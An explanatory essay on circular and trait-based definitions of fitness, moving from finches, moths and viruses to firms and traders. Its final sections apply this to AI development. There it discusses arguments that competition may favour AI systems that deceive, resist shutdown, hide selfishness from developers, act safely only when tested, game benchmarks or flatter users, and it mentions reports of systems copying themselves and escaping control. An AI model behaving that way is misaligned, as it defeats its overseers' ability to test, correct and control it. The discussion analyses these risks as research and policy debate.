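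Adding measurements of selection and inheritance helps most over a single generation, and even then it can fail badly. It can fail even when people decide which individuals reproduce, so that the criterion of selection is known. In *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics*, experimenters selected one line for large bodies and another for small. Body size changed less than the equation predicted, and drift and estimation error could not explain the gap. Age at maturity changed in the opposite direction from the prediction. This may be partly because the experimenters had no direct measurement of inheritance in the starting population and had to estimate it from a control line. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* examined populations that spent 50 generations in very salty conditions. Expected and observed selection agreed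 for every trait in at least one of three replicate populations, but for body size and one other trait they disagreed in two of them.

I would therefore not read the finches' error of 0.02 mm as typical.

Trait-based measures are most useful when there is no growth to extend, as with a new variant, or when the cause of the growth is about to disappear, as with soot. While conditions stay the same, they seldom give a better estimate than a recent growth rate, and pinning moths or altering spikes takes far more work than counting. The moths are the clearest success, over decades, and there the trait affected survival mainly through one kind of predator. For viruses, the evidence supports the more modest claim that binding and escape help to explain which lineages grow.

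Nosil and colleagues give two reasons why evolution can be hard to predict. One is that chance determines which mutations arise and which individuals happen to die. The other is that biologists lack data about the environment, how it affects survival, or the genetics of the trait. Nosil's team thinks both reasons probably apply at once, and that more fieldwork and experiments can reduce the lack of data. For the finches, they suggest better climate models and better data on how rainfall changes the supply of seeds. Woods and colleagues' clones have a bit of both problems, since a biologist can test which mutations would help a clone but can't know which of them will arise before it dies out.

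## Selection arguments about firms and traders

Blume and Easley (2007) note in *Market Competition and Selection* that most economic models assume that firms maximise profits with full knowledge of their technology, and that investors hold correct beliefs. Hardly anyone takes these assumptions literally, but economists have often defended them with a selection-based explanation. They argue that firms that waste money go bankrupt, and traders who misjudge the odds lose their wealth to those who judge them better, so the survivors behave roughly as the models assume. This defence has content only if a firm's efficiency and a trader's accuracy are defined independently of whether the firm stays in business and the trader stays rich.

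### Profits without foresight

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argued that "maximise profits" gives a firm no guidance when the future is uncertain. Each investment has a range of possible profits, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can tell beforehand which investment will earn more. One may have a higher average profit and another a smaller risk of a loss. But firms don't need to maximise anything to survive. Those that make a profit stay in business, whether through calculation or luck, and those that make losses disappear. To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, who may also be unable to tell which investment is best.

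Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict this before anyone runs out. If the stations move to another road, she can predict where the traffic will be next.

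His economic example is a rise in wages. Suppose one firm spends $50 a day on machines and employs ten workers, while another spends $120 and employs four. Each sells its output for $190 a day. At a daily wage of $10, they make profits of $40 and $30. At $15, the first loses $10 a day and the second still makes $10. The industry will end up using fewer workers per machine even if every owner truthfully says he never adjusts his workforce. Profit is a trait-based measure of fitness here, since the economist calculates it from payrolls and prices without counting bankruptcies, and her prediction would be wrong if the firms with more workers outlasted the others.

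Alchian also argued that survival alone proves little. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. Alchian estimated that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand. (The standard formula gives slightly fewer, about 80 and 8.) A firm that has lasted a century may therefore have been no better than its rivals. To judge whether it was, one would have to know how many firms started and what risks they took.

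### As if they maximised

Milton Friedman, who had reached a similar idea independently, drew a stronger conclusion in a 1953 essay. He wrote that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each one sought the most sunlight, although leaves seek nothing and grow better where there is more sun. Firms may likewise decide by habit or by chance. Those whose decisions happen to match those of an informed profit-maximiser will prosper and expand, and the rest will lose resources unless someone supplies more from outside. Friedman concluded that economists may therefore treat firms as if they maximised their expected returns.

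Friedman's conclusion that surviving firms act as if they maximise profit doesn't follow from Alchian's argument, in which a firm survives if it makes any profit at all. If every bakery in a town could earn $100,000 a year but earns between $20,000 and $60,000, they all stay open without maximising profit. His conclusion requires either competition so fierce that anything less than the best decision brings a loss, or growth that depends closely on profit.

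Selection arguments about firms become circular when economists measure efficiency only by survival. They infer that a firm is efficient from the fact that it survived, then cite the survival of efficient firms as evidence that markets select for efficiency. In 1958 the economist George Stigler turned the first step into a method for finding the most efficient size of firm. He sorted an industry's firms by size and looked at which sizes gained a larger share of output. In American steel between 1930 and 1951, the smallest companies and the very largest lost share, so he classed both sizes as inefficient. He defined efficiency as success in meeting every problem an owner faces, from labour disputes to government regulation. With that definition, his figures can support a forecast that medium-sized companies will go on gaining share, but they can't explain why those companies gained it or show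 that the market rewards low costs rather than, say, political connections.

Friedman thought the selection argument was less important evidence for profit maximisation than the hypothesis's record. He said that economists had applied the hypothesis countless times and its predictions had repeatedly held, though he admitted that this record was very hard to document. If the record is good, it supports the hypothesis whether or not the selection argument works.

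Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that economists who believe in profit maximisation because of selection should put the selection process into their models. In models that do so, selection favours profit-maximisers when firms can grow only by reinvesting their earnings, but the economy need not become efficient. When firms can also attract outside investment, selection may not favour profit-maximisers, because money then flows to the firms that investors expect to do well.

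### What firms pass on

Edith Penrose attacked the analogy with biology in 1952. Her main argument, according to Levallois in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, was that owners deliberately pursue profits, and an analogy that ignores this motive leaves out one of the main causes of what firms do. She also thought that talk of natural selection gave the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'" and diverted attention from ethics and public policy. In a footnote she quoted John D. Rockefeller, who had described the growth of a large business as "merely a survival of the fittest" and compared it to a rose grown by sacrificing the buds around it. Levallois reports that she became much less hostile to evolutionary economics later in life.

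Another of Penrose's objections bears directly on circularity. Alchian's economist knows the conditions of survival although the firms don't, and Penrose saw no reason why economists should know this when the people running the businesses do not. Anyone who knows which firms will survive knows how to make a profit. Garcia Gojon (2023), in *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing*, similarly concludes that the realistic starting point is the deliberate pursuit of profit, guided by entrepreneurs' judgement.

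The objection is fair against anyone who claims to predict which firm will win, but Alchian's argument doesn't require such a prediction. An economist can know that higher labour costs will hurt firms with many workers without knowing which of them will close. Penrose does identify a real difference between firms and moths, though. Pale moths can't turn dark in response to a biologist's findings, but if a published study finds that one way of running a factory is more profitable, rivals may copy it and shrink the advantage.

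Alchian named imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, objected that selection can change an industry only if firms that do well this year keep behaving the same way next year. Alchian had not explained what keeps their behaviour stable or carries it to other firms.

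How much selection improves pricing across an industry depends on whether firms keep their pricing rules. Suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms that price well, and each year those firms grow by 10 per cent while the others shrink by 10 per cent. If firms keep their rules, the good pricers' share of output rises to 55 per cent after one year and 88 per cent after ten. If chance determines each firm's pricing anew every year, the share of output that is well priced starts each year at about half, however large the difference in growth rates. Copying may not help much either, because a rival can see that a firm has done well without seeing why, and if the firm did well by accident, there is no method to copy. Winter added that selection is weak where competition is weak.

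Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson proposed a mechanism for selection among firms in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). A firm has routines, its regular ways of hiring, setting prices, ordering stock and deciding what to research. Training and habit preserve them when employees leave. A profitable firm expands and takes its routines into new branches, so they come to govern more of the industry's output. A firm in trouble searches for better routines or imitates another firm's. Routines therefore function partly like genes, although a firm can change its routines during its lifetime and is most likely to do so when they fail.

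Nelson and Winter also simulated an economy of such firms, which looked for new techniques only when profits were poor. The simulation reproduced the broad pattern of American growth from 1909 to 1949, which economists had usually explained by assuming that firms maximise profits. So a maximising model can fit the data even if no firm maximises, much as Friedman said. But that fit is no reason to prefer his account of firms to Nelson and Winter's.

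Routines answer Winter's question about inheritance but don't settle which routines are better. An economist who judges them by which ones spread is using Stigler's method again. But researchers can change a firm's routines, unlike Stigler's size classes. In an experiment published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of plants at large Indian textile firms free consulting on practices such as recording defects, maintaining looms and tracking stock. Productivity rose by about 17 per cent in the first year, and within three years the firms that received the help had opened more plants than the others. The experiment covered only 17 firms, but it is the closest equivalent in economics to painting a pale moth dark. It also counts against Friedman's argument, because these firms had stayed in business for years without practices that would have paid for themselves.

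### Efficient plants and popular plants

Economists can't usually experiment on whole industries, but they can measure a plant's productivity in one year and check later whether the plant has closed. The usual measure is revenue productivity, the value of a plant's sales relative to the labour, materials and machinery it uses. This measure mixes efficiency with price. Suppose two ice plants use the same inputs. One makes 110 blocks and sells them at 90 cents each, for $99, while the other makes 90 blocks and sells them at $1.15 each, for $103.50. Revenue productivity ranks the second plant higher, although it makes less ice.

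Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson separated the two in 2008. They chose eleven American industries with nearly uniform products, including ready-mixed concrete, bread and block ice, so that they could count physical output. Their data covered almost 18,000 plant observations from five censuses between 1977 and 1997. Plants with higher physical productivity tended to charge less, as expected if they passed on lower costs. They were also less likely to close before the next census, so these markets select for efficiency, which could have turned out to be false.

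But demand affected plants' survival more than physical productivity did. When Foster and colleagues considered both together, a plant one standard deviation above average in physical productivity was roughly 1 percentage point less likely to close, while a plant one standard deviation above average in demand was roughly 5 points less likely. Survival depends on profit, and a plant can be profitable because it is efficient or because its customers will pay more. New plants were at least as efficient as established ones but charged lower prices, so the older revenue measures had understated their efficiency.

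The two measures are not equally good explanations of survival. Concrete produced per worker and per machine can be measured without knowing which plants survive. Foster and colleagues estimated demand from how much a plant sold compared with the sales expected at its price. Strong demand in 1982 therefore means high sales that year, so using it to predict survival to 1987 is closer to using an earlier outcome to predict a later one. The demand estimate also doesn't show whether customers came for better concrete or because the plant was the nearest to their building sites.

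If selection were fast, inefficient plants would be rare. Syverson found in 2004 that in a typical narrow American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th.

Studies of growth also find a modest effect. In 2015, Giovanni Dosi and colleagues compared manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and found that productivity accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in how fast firms' sales grew. Most of that came from changes in a firm's own productivity, and relatively little from whether it was already more productive than its rivals. The selection argument depends on a steady advantage over rivals, so this is weak support for it. Firms may also grow and become more productive together for a common reason, such as a surge in orders that keeps the machines busy.

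The strength of selection varies with place and period. Eric Bartelsman, Haltiwanger and Stefano Scarpetta measured in 2013 how far workers were concentrated in the more productive firms of each industry. In American manufacturing, this concentration made industry productivity about 50 per cent higher than if employment had been unrelated to productivity. In Western Europe the figure was 20 to 30 per cent, and in the formerly planned economies of Eastern Europe it was close to zero in the early 1990s and then rose. Ryan Decker and colleagues reported in 2020 that productivity differences between American businesses had grown since the 1980s, but that employment had become less responsive to them. An economist can identify the more efficient firm in advance, but how well its efficiency predicts its growth depends on the country and the decade.

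### Two traders and a coin

For traders, economists have a definition of fitness that mentions neither profit nor survival. Alvaro Sandroni proved the central result in 2000, and Blume and Easley extended it. Each trader has a survival index:

*index = ln β − D*

Here *β* is the trader's discount factor, the weight she gives to consumption next period relative to consumption now, so a patient trader has a *β* close to 1. *D* is the divergence of her beliefs from the true probabilities, the same quantity that measured how badly a plant's mix of seeds matched the climate. Under certain conditions, the trader with the highest index ends up with almost everything.

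A trader with perfectly accurate beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of ln 0.95 − 0, or −0.051. A second trader, with a divergence of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.97, has an index of ln 0.97 − 0.01, or −0.040. The second trader ends up with the wealth despite his mistaken beliefs because his index is higher.

A market in bets on a fair coin shows how. A divergence of 0.01 is about what a trader has if he thinks the coin lands heads 57 per cent of the time. Suppose that each trader saves a fraction of wealth equal to the discount factor and divides it between heads and tails according to his or her beliefs. (This is the best plan for someone whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption.) After each toss, the second trader's wealth relative to the first's changes by these factors:

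- heads: (0.97 × 0.57) / (0.95 × 0.50) = 1.164
- tails: (0.97 × 0.43) / (0.95 × 0.50) = 0.878

A head and a tail together multiply his wealth relative to hers by 1.022, a gain of about 1.1 per cent per toss. If they start with equal wealth, he will typically have about three times as much as she does after 100 tosses and more than 200 times as much after 500, though he still has about a one in four chance of being behind after 100. If both were equally patient, his error would cost him 1 per cent of his relative wealth per toss, and his share of their wealth, rather than hers, would shrink towards zero.

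The general proof compares what the two traders choose to consume. Each buys claims on every possible future until a little more consumption is worth its price. Because both face the same prices,

*u₁′ / u₂′ = constant × (β₂ᵗ p₂) / (β₁ᵗ p₁)*

where *u′* is the value a trader places on slightly more consumption after *t* periods, and *p* is the probability that the trader gave in advance to the whole sequence of events that then occurred. Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* turns the right-hand side, over a long time, into trader 2's index minus trader 1's. If trader 1 has the higher index, the ratio on the left falls towards zero. Total consumption is limited, so *u₁′* can't fall to zero, and *u₂′* must instead grow without limit. That happens only if trader 2's consumption dwindles to nothing. The shape of the traders' preferences about risk doesn't affect who wins.

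The proof requires complete markets, in which traders can buy a claim on every possible event. Total resources must neither vanish nor grow without limit; if they do grow without limit, attitudes to risk can also matter. Traders must plan ahead according to their own beliefs, and each must value consumption so highly when it is nearly zero that nobody knowingly risks having none.

The result only partly supports the idea that markets reward accuracy. Patience works like a payoff that differs between types, so a trader can win by saving more without forecasting any better. We therefore can't infer from the second trader's fortune that he understood the coin. Even among equally patient traders, selection can be slow. A trader with a divergence of 0.01 a year takes about 69 years to lose half his wealth relative to an accurate rival, and Hongjun Yan calculated in 2008 that an investor with plausible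 errors about economic growth might take hundreds of years to lose half his wealth.

An economist can calculate the index without knowing the traders' final wealth. In a laboratory, she could ask traders for their odds, offer them choices between money now and money later, examine the coin, and name the eventual winner before the first toss. Stock markets are harder because nobody can examine the true probabilities. If she estimates them from the same returns that made some investors rich, she will tend to find that the rich investors had accurate beliefs, so she has to estimate them from other data or from an earlier period.

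### Bets that nobody can place

Real markets are incomplete. For example, most people can't buy insurance against a fall in their own wages. Blume and Easley showed that when markets are incomplete, traders with mistaken beliefs can survive and even drive out traders with accurate beliefs.

Suppose traders can buy only one asset, which pays every holder at the same rate. The trader who misjudges the coin can't bet on it, so his error loses him no money. Suppose also that the two traders are equally patient, but one overestimates what the asset will pay and so saves 97 per cent of her wealth, while the accurate trader saves 95. The mistaken trader's relative wealth grows by about 2 per cent each period. She would be better off by her own standards if she knew the truth and consumed more, but her error makes her richer. An index of patience and accuracy no longer predicts which trader will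 win, because the economist also needs to know how each trader's beliefs affect saving and which assets are for sale.

In a model published in 1990, Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann had already described another way for mistaken investors to prosper. They studied noise traders, who trade on false beliefs that they mistake for information. Friedman had argued that such people would buy high, sell low and lose their money to better-informed investors. De Long and colleagues showed why better-informed investors might not take that money. The noise traders' changing moods make prices unpredictable, and an informed investor who must sell soon may have to do so after prices have moved further against her. That risk limits how much she will bet against them. If the noise traders are usually too optimistic, they hold more of the risky asset and earn more of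 the reward for bearing the risk they create.

Higher average returns don't guarantee survival, for the same reason that type B fell behind in good and bad years. De Long and colleagues therefore wrote a second paper, published in 1991, on the long-run wealth of noise traders who underestimate how much returns vary. The yearly growth of an investor's wealth is roughly her average return minus half the variance of her returns. Suppose shares return an average of 6 per cent a year more than a safe asset, with a variance of 0.04. Three equally cautious investors differ only in how large they think that variance is.

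| Variance the investor assumes | Proportion of wealth in shares | Growth above the safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (correct) | 50% | 2.5% a year |
| 0.02 | 100% | 4.0% a year |
| 0.0067 | 300%, with borrowed money | 0% a year |

If we ignore spending, the investor who estimates the variance at half its true value will typically have about twice as much as the accurate investor after fifty years. The accurate investor dislikes risk and has chosen to give up some growth for safety, so she isn't making a mistake. The third investor's error is large enough to eliminate the advantage.

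The 1991 model holds prices fixed by assuming that noise traders are too few to affect them, so it doesn't contradict the result about complete markets, where prices adjust until one trader's gain is another's loss. Leonid Kogan and colleagues showed in 2006 that traders with mistaken beliefs can still affect prices after their share of total wealth has become negligible, because they bet heavily on extreme events that others consider very unlikely.

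## Who or what sets the fitness of AI systems

Alchian and Friedman expected competition to select firms by what they earn. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied similar reasoning to AI systems. He argued that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour systems that deceive people, seek power and resist shutdown, even if few developers want them. He based this on two claims, that natural selection may come to dominate AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

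### Variation, retention and spread

For the first half, Hendrycks uses Lewontin's three conditions, worded so that they don't mention genes.

Selection requires AI systems to vary, and Hendrycks expects that they will, because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. He cites Fisher's theorem as showing that more variation means faster adaptation, but the theorem concerns variance in fitness. A hundred agents with different writing styles have no variance in fitness if people copy them all equally often. The premise that AI systems vary therefore already depends on what fitness means.

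Selection also requires later systems to resemble earlier ones. This condition is easy to grant because developers modify existing models, reuse data and designs, and imitate their rivals. Hendrycks adds that retention doesn't require reproduction, which makes the condition easier to meet but leaves it unclear what to count. Suppose a company retires a model after a year, and three rivals train new models by the same method. The retired model has no running copies left, but three other models use its method. Before seeing the results, a forecaster has to choose whether to count running copies of a model or models that use its method.

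Finally, variants have to spread at different rates. Hendrycks calls the degree to which an AI system spreads its fitness, so he defines fitness by the same outcome it is supposed to explain. That is harmless here, because anyone can check that some chatbots gain users faster than others. But "the fitter systems will spread" then adds nothing to the premise, and we need a claim about the systems' traits to know which ones will spread.

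Hendrycks expects AI systems to spread if they are accurate, efficient or useful, but also if they merely seem useful or are hard to switch off. An auditor could test the claim about switching off by scoring how much trouble each customer would have removing a system, then checking five years later which systems remain. But Hendrycks weakens the claim by writing that a system that doesn't preserve itself is less likely to propagate "by definition". Chickens do little to save themselves from slaughter, yet they are the most numerous birds on Earth because people breed them. His own example of web browsers also counts against him. Microsoft stopped users from removing Internet Explorer, and some websites required it, but people still abandoned it for better browsers.

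### Two meanings of "selfish"

The second half of the argument has a similar problem. Hendrycks describes selfish organisms as those that tend to make their own information more likely to propagate, often at the expense of others, and says that neither lions nor AI systems need to intend this. With that description substituted for "selfish", "selection favours selfish systems" becomes "systems that tend to spread themselves will spread". This is hard to deny, but it also covers a harmless translation program that spreads because people like it.

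The worrying forecast requires selfishness in the ordinary sense, and Hendrycks does offer an argument for that. An agent ordered never to break the law has fewer options than one ordered not to get caught, so the second will do better whenever an undetected offence would benefit it.

Whether law-breaking AI agents spread more than law-abiding ones depends on how often people detect their offences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that law-abiding agents gain 20 per cent more users a year, while law-breaking ones gain 30 per cent until someone finds out and the developer withdraws them. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent a year, the law-breakers' users multiply by an expected 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17 a year, which is 17 per cent growth, and the law-abiding agents are fitter. If the chance is 5 per cent, the law-breakers' expected growth is 23.5 per cent. But a single discovery removes every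 copy of a model, and even at 5 per cent a year, the chance of that within ten years is 40 per cent.

A forecaster could estimate the gain from an offence and the chance of discovery before either kind of agent had spread. Hendrycks also accepts that people can change these quantities. He recommends incentives, automated inspection and institutions that would make selfish agents less fit, so he is forecasting what will happen if such measures are weak.

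### Domesticated machines

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They borrow an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, individuals inherit their traits from a few parents, small changes usually have small effects on success, and success depends more on an individual's own features than on luck.

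AI development differs from these cases. Companies borrow improvements from one another, so one system can combine features from several lines of descent. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do, so they can make large jumps instead of waiting for small undirected changes to accumulate. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people decide which systems to develop and release.

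Critics accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds have become meek and obedient because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. If "natural selection" includes dog breeding, it doesn't reliably produce selfishness. If it means only blind selection, Hendrycks has to show that AI systems undergo blind selection, and meeting Lewontin's conditions doesn't prove that they do.

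This criticism seems right. Boudry and Friederich propose domestication instead, which they define by control of reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. AI systems have so far been fully domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry says in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. A domesticated system can still be dangerous. An army that selects AI systems for lethality has domesticated them too, just as some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness.

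One objection is that an AI system might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. A small calculation supports them. If 90 of 1,000 variants are openly selfish and 10 hide their selfishness, discarding the 90 raises the share of hidden ones only from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. The hidden ones will keep spreading only if they have some further advantage, such as higher test scores. But the danger needn't come from selection, since training could produce a deceptive system in a single generation. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this but set it aside as not Darwinian.

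Boudry and Friederich also deny that market competition must make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and because passengers avoid airlines that seem unsafe. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. So competition can reward safety, but accidents per flight are public and easy to compare. People who use an AI system notice at once whether it is helpful, but may never learn that it has a rare dangerous tendency. Boudry and Friederich themselves point out that AI has far more uses than an aeroplane and that its designers understand it less well.

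### What a breeder can see

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They separate breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which people do neither. They worry more about breeder scenarios than Boudry and Friederich do.

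*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two reasons for this. One is that animal breeders have selected traits that don't affect their control over the animals' reproduction, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which they measure with benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). A more capable system may also be better at deceiving people and escaping control, so selection for high scores could make evasive systems more common without anyone intending it.

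The other reason is that imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help systems escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The comparison holds only if the systems that escape also multiply, since otherwise they have no descendants to inherit those traits. If they do multiply, one escape can be enough for uncontrolled systems to outnumber controlled ones. Suppose developers keep a steady 1,000 systems under control, and one more escapes and doubles its numbers every week. After ten weeks, there are 1,024 uncontrolled systems.

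In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry treats the breeder scenario as another name for domestication. Developers already use repeated variation and selection to improve prompts and whole models, but people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. In a commentary in the same journal in July, he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it is.

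Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex AI systems will be able to judge only the systems' outward behaviour. Rare catastrophic failures may therefore escape testing. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in a million tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the failure. If customers then give the model 100 million tasks, it will fail about 100 times. The developer may have written that a model must never fail this way to be released, but in practice required only that it not do so in 10,000 tests.

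Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that developers will probably have to judge by behaviour, but points out that breeders have always done so, selecting dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He and Friederich had already noted that breeding without this knowledge sometimes went badly, as when crop breeders produced poisonous potatoes.

That answers the claim that such selection isn't domestication, but it doesn't address the worry about safety. Farmers can stop growing a poisonous potato after it has made some people ill, whereas Müller and colleagues fear failures that allow no second attempt. A potato also contains the same poison whether or not anyone is testing it, but a model that recognises a test could behave safely only while being tested. Hendrycks compares AI systems with Volkswagen's cars, whose software reduced emissions only during official tests.

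Boudry thinks that talk of AI deception is misleading. A moth's deceptive wing pattern spreads because it fools predators, but he says that a language model's propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives people once it is in use. It can, though, if a company trains its next model on users' ratings and users rate flattering falsehoods highly. The tendency to produce them will then carry over because it fools people, whether or not the model wants anything. People can stop this by changing what they reward, but they can't change which moths predators eat.

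The two sides disagree less about ecosystem settings. Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves in tests. They don't attribute the copying to evolution, but they think the copying could lead to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

### Benchmarks and the decision to release

A developer, like a pigeon breeder, can write down a criterion before choosing which models to keep. Suppose a developer says it will keep the models that score highest on a coding benchmark, then trains four and releases two. The claim is false if either released model scored lower than one that was held back.

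| Model | Benchmark score | Cost per task | Safety test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 91 | $4.00 | Failed | Shelved |
| Q | 88 | $1.00 | Passed | Released |
| R | 85 | $3.00 | Passed | Shelved |
| S | 80 | $0.30 | Passed | Released |

The developer would have released P and Q if it had followed the stated criterion, so it must have decided some other way. Another rule fits the decisions: reject any model that fails the safety test, then release the highest-scoring and the cheapest of the rest. But there are only six ways to choose two models from four, so it is easy to find a rule that fits afterwards. To test the rule, an outsider has to apply it to the next four models before the developer decides. If the developer says only that it released "the best models overall" and never explains how it weighed score, cost and safety, its judgement is a same-outcome measure, like Stigler's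 efficient sizes of firm.

Boudry and Friederich would expect the developer to shelve P, since they think developers will try to weed out systems that show signs of danger. If the developer set a pass mark before the safety test, "shelved because it failed" applies a criterion that existed before the decision. If not, someone may have set the standard after seeing how P behaved. The decision could still be sensible, but outsiders would find it harder to predict the next one.

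Shelving a model doesn't necessarily end its lineage, because the developer could reuse its data, training methods or internal settings in a successor. A forecaster who counts released models would record the shelved model as a failure, while one who counts what later models inherit might record it as a success.

A criterion can stop measuring what a developer cares about, even if the developer applies it faithfully. Hendrycks points out that some countries introduced high-stakes school tests to encourage learning, but found that the tests encouraged pupils to score well instead, sometimes by cheating. If AI systems can raise their scores in similar ways, a developer who keeps the best scorers may be selecting for skill at manipulating the test.

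### Forecasts without a breeder

Each AI developer has its own criteria, and its customers have others, but nobody decides which kinds of system will be common in ten years, so commercial AI is not purely a case of deliberate breeding. Darwin described an intermediate case that he called unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best without planning to change the breed. Customers may similarly make a trait common by renewing the subscriptions they enjoy. A benchmark score can at most predict their choices, and it can fail to do so if they care more about price or flattery than about what the benchmark measures.

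A full ecosystem has no stated criterion to check. "The agents best suited to the open internet will spread" is a forecast only if someone specifies what makes an agent well suited to it. Alchian's payroll example suggests how. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents pay $10 a day for computing power, earn $12 a day by selling services, and need $100 to set up a new copy. Each can afford a copy every 50 days. If the price of the same computing power rises to $13 a day, they all lose money and their numbers should fall. An agent that earns as much with half the computing power should survive the price rise. This measures fitness by a trait, and the forecast would be wrong if, for example, people found and removed the efficient agents faster than the others.

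Analogies with living things need the same kind of support. Boudry argues that parasites almost never kill off their host populations and that viruses often become less lethal. The HUN-REN statement warns that an efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later divert resources that people need to live. A parasite that needs living hosts to spread does worse if it kills them too quickly, so Boudry's analogy is stronger if AI agents would depend on people to run power stations and make chips, and the HUN-REN warning is more persuasive if they wouldn't. Someone could investigate that dependence before any agents had spread.

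Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to be able to tell when a system is acquiring the capacity to evolve. They propose checking five things:

- whether it can replicate itself or create new instances without human help
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- how new variants arise
- what selects between them
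- what the system can reach, such as cloud computing or robots

Rana and Singh would also tie release to conditions set beforehand, including shutdown tests and a ban on unsupervised self-deployment. This would prevent a developer from choosing the pass mark after seeing the result. But they don't specify how much persistence or variation would be too much.

Their list of possible selection pressures includes survival, along with rewards, benchmarks, engagement and market performance. If an assessor explained an agent's survival by selection for survival, her explanation would be circular. She would need to name a trait, such as low computing costs or the ability to pass inspections, and check whether agents that had it lasted longer. Rana and Singh propose that developers keep lineage records, which would help her do this. If the records described each variant's traits at its creation, she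 could predict which variants would last before finding out which were still running.

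## Forecasting which training lineages will dominate

Lineage records of the kind Rana and Singh propose need a rule for deciding which models descend from which. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats whole trained models as the organisms and recognises several kinds of descent:

- A developer can continue from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).
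- Fine-tuning trains a copy of the model further, usually on a narrower set of examples.
- Distillation trains a new model to imitate an older one's outputs.
- Retraining produces a new model by the parent's methods, with changes to its design, data or objective.

In this scheme, training a single model counts as development, like an animal's growth from an egg. Selection happens when people keep, copy or build on some models more than others.

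These kinds of descent can give different answers about which lineage is ahead. Suppose developers fine-tune model M into 40 others and model N into 5, but also train 60 new models on N's outputs. M leads 40 to 5 if descendants must inherit weights, but N leads 65 to 40 if distillation also counts. Developers can also average the weights of M and N to make a model with two parents. Design ideas also spread between laboratories that share no weights.

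Distilled models may also inherit only part of what their parents can do. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) trained a network, starting from random weights, to imitate a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base. After training on 2 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from the parent, the child had recovered about a third of the parent's margin over chance on benchmarks.

### Fitness from a task ecology

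A task ecology is the mixture of tasks that developers train or judge a model on. Dalla Riva asks which states of the world a model must tell apart to predict text as well as possible.

Suppose the next word in a report is "umbrella" with probability 0.9 on rainy days and 0.5 on cloudy days, and that both are equally common. A model that can't distinguish them does best by always predicting 0.7. Its average error, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next, is 0.61, compared with 0.51 for a model that can distinguish them. Dalla Riva proves that this excess of 0.10 disappears only if the model merges no states that the training text distinguishes. If the difference matters in one context out of a thousand, the average excess is 0.0001, and pressure towards simpler models may remove the distinction.

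In Dalla Riva's theory of selection, a lineage with less excess error is fitter. This measure of fitness is trait-based, because an investigator can calculate excess error from the texts and the model's predictions without knowing which models anyone later copied. The claim that developers build more often on models with less excess error could therefore turn out to be false.

Developers, though, also choose by benchmarks and users' preferences, which form a second task ecology. A proof's validity may hardly affect the next word but matter a great deal to a mathematician choosing a model. The model that predicts text best can therefore lose to one that keeps the distinctions its buyers care about.

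Dalla Riva tested the theory on populations of very small language models trained on translations of books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Fitter models had a higher chance of becoming parents, and selection lowered the average error weakly but persistently. Dalla Riva set this selection rule, so the result is not evidence that companies follow it. Dalla Riva considers the theory's assumptions more plausible for these laboratory populations than for commercial markets, where tasks may change quickly or a model's success may depend on which rivals are present.

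### A tree of programs

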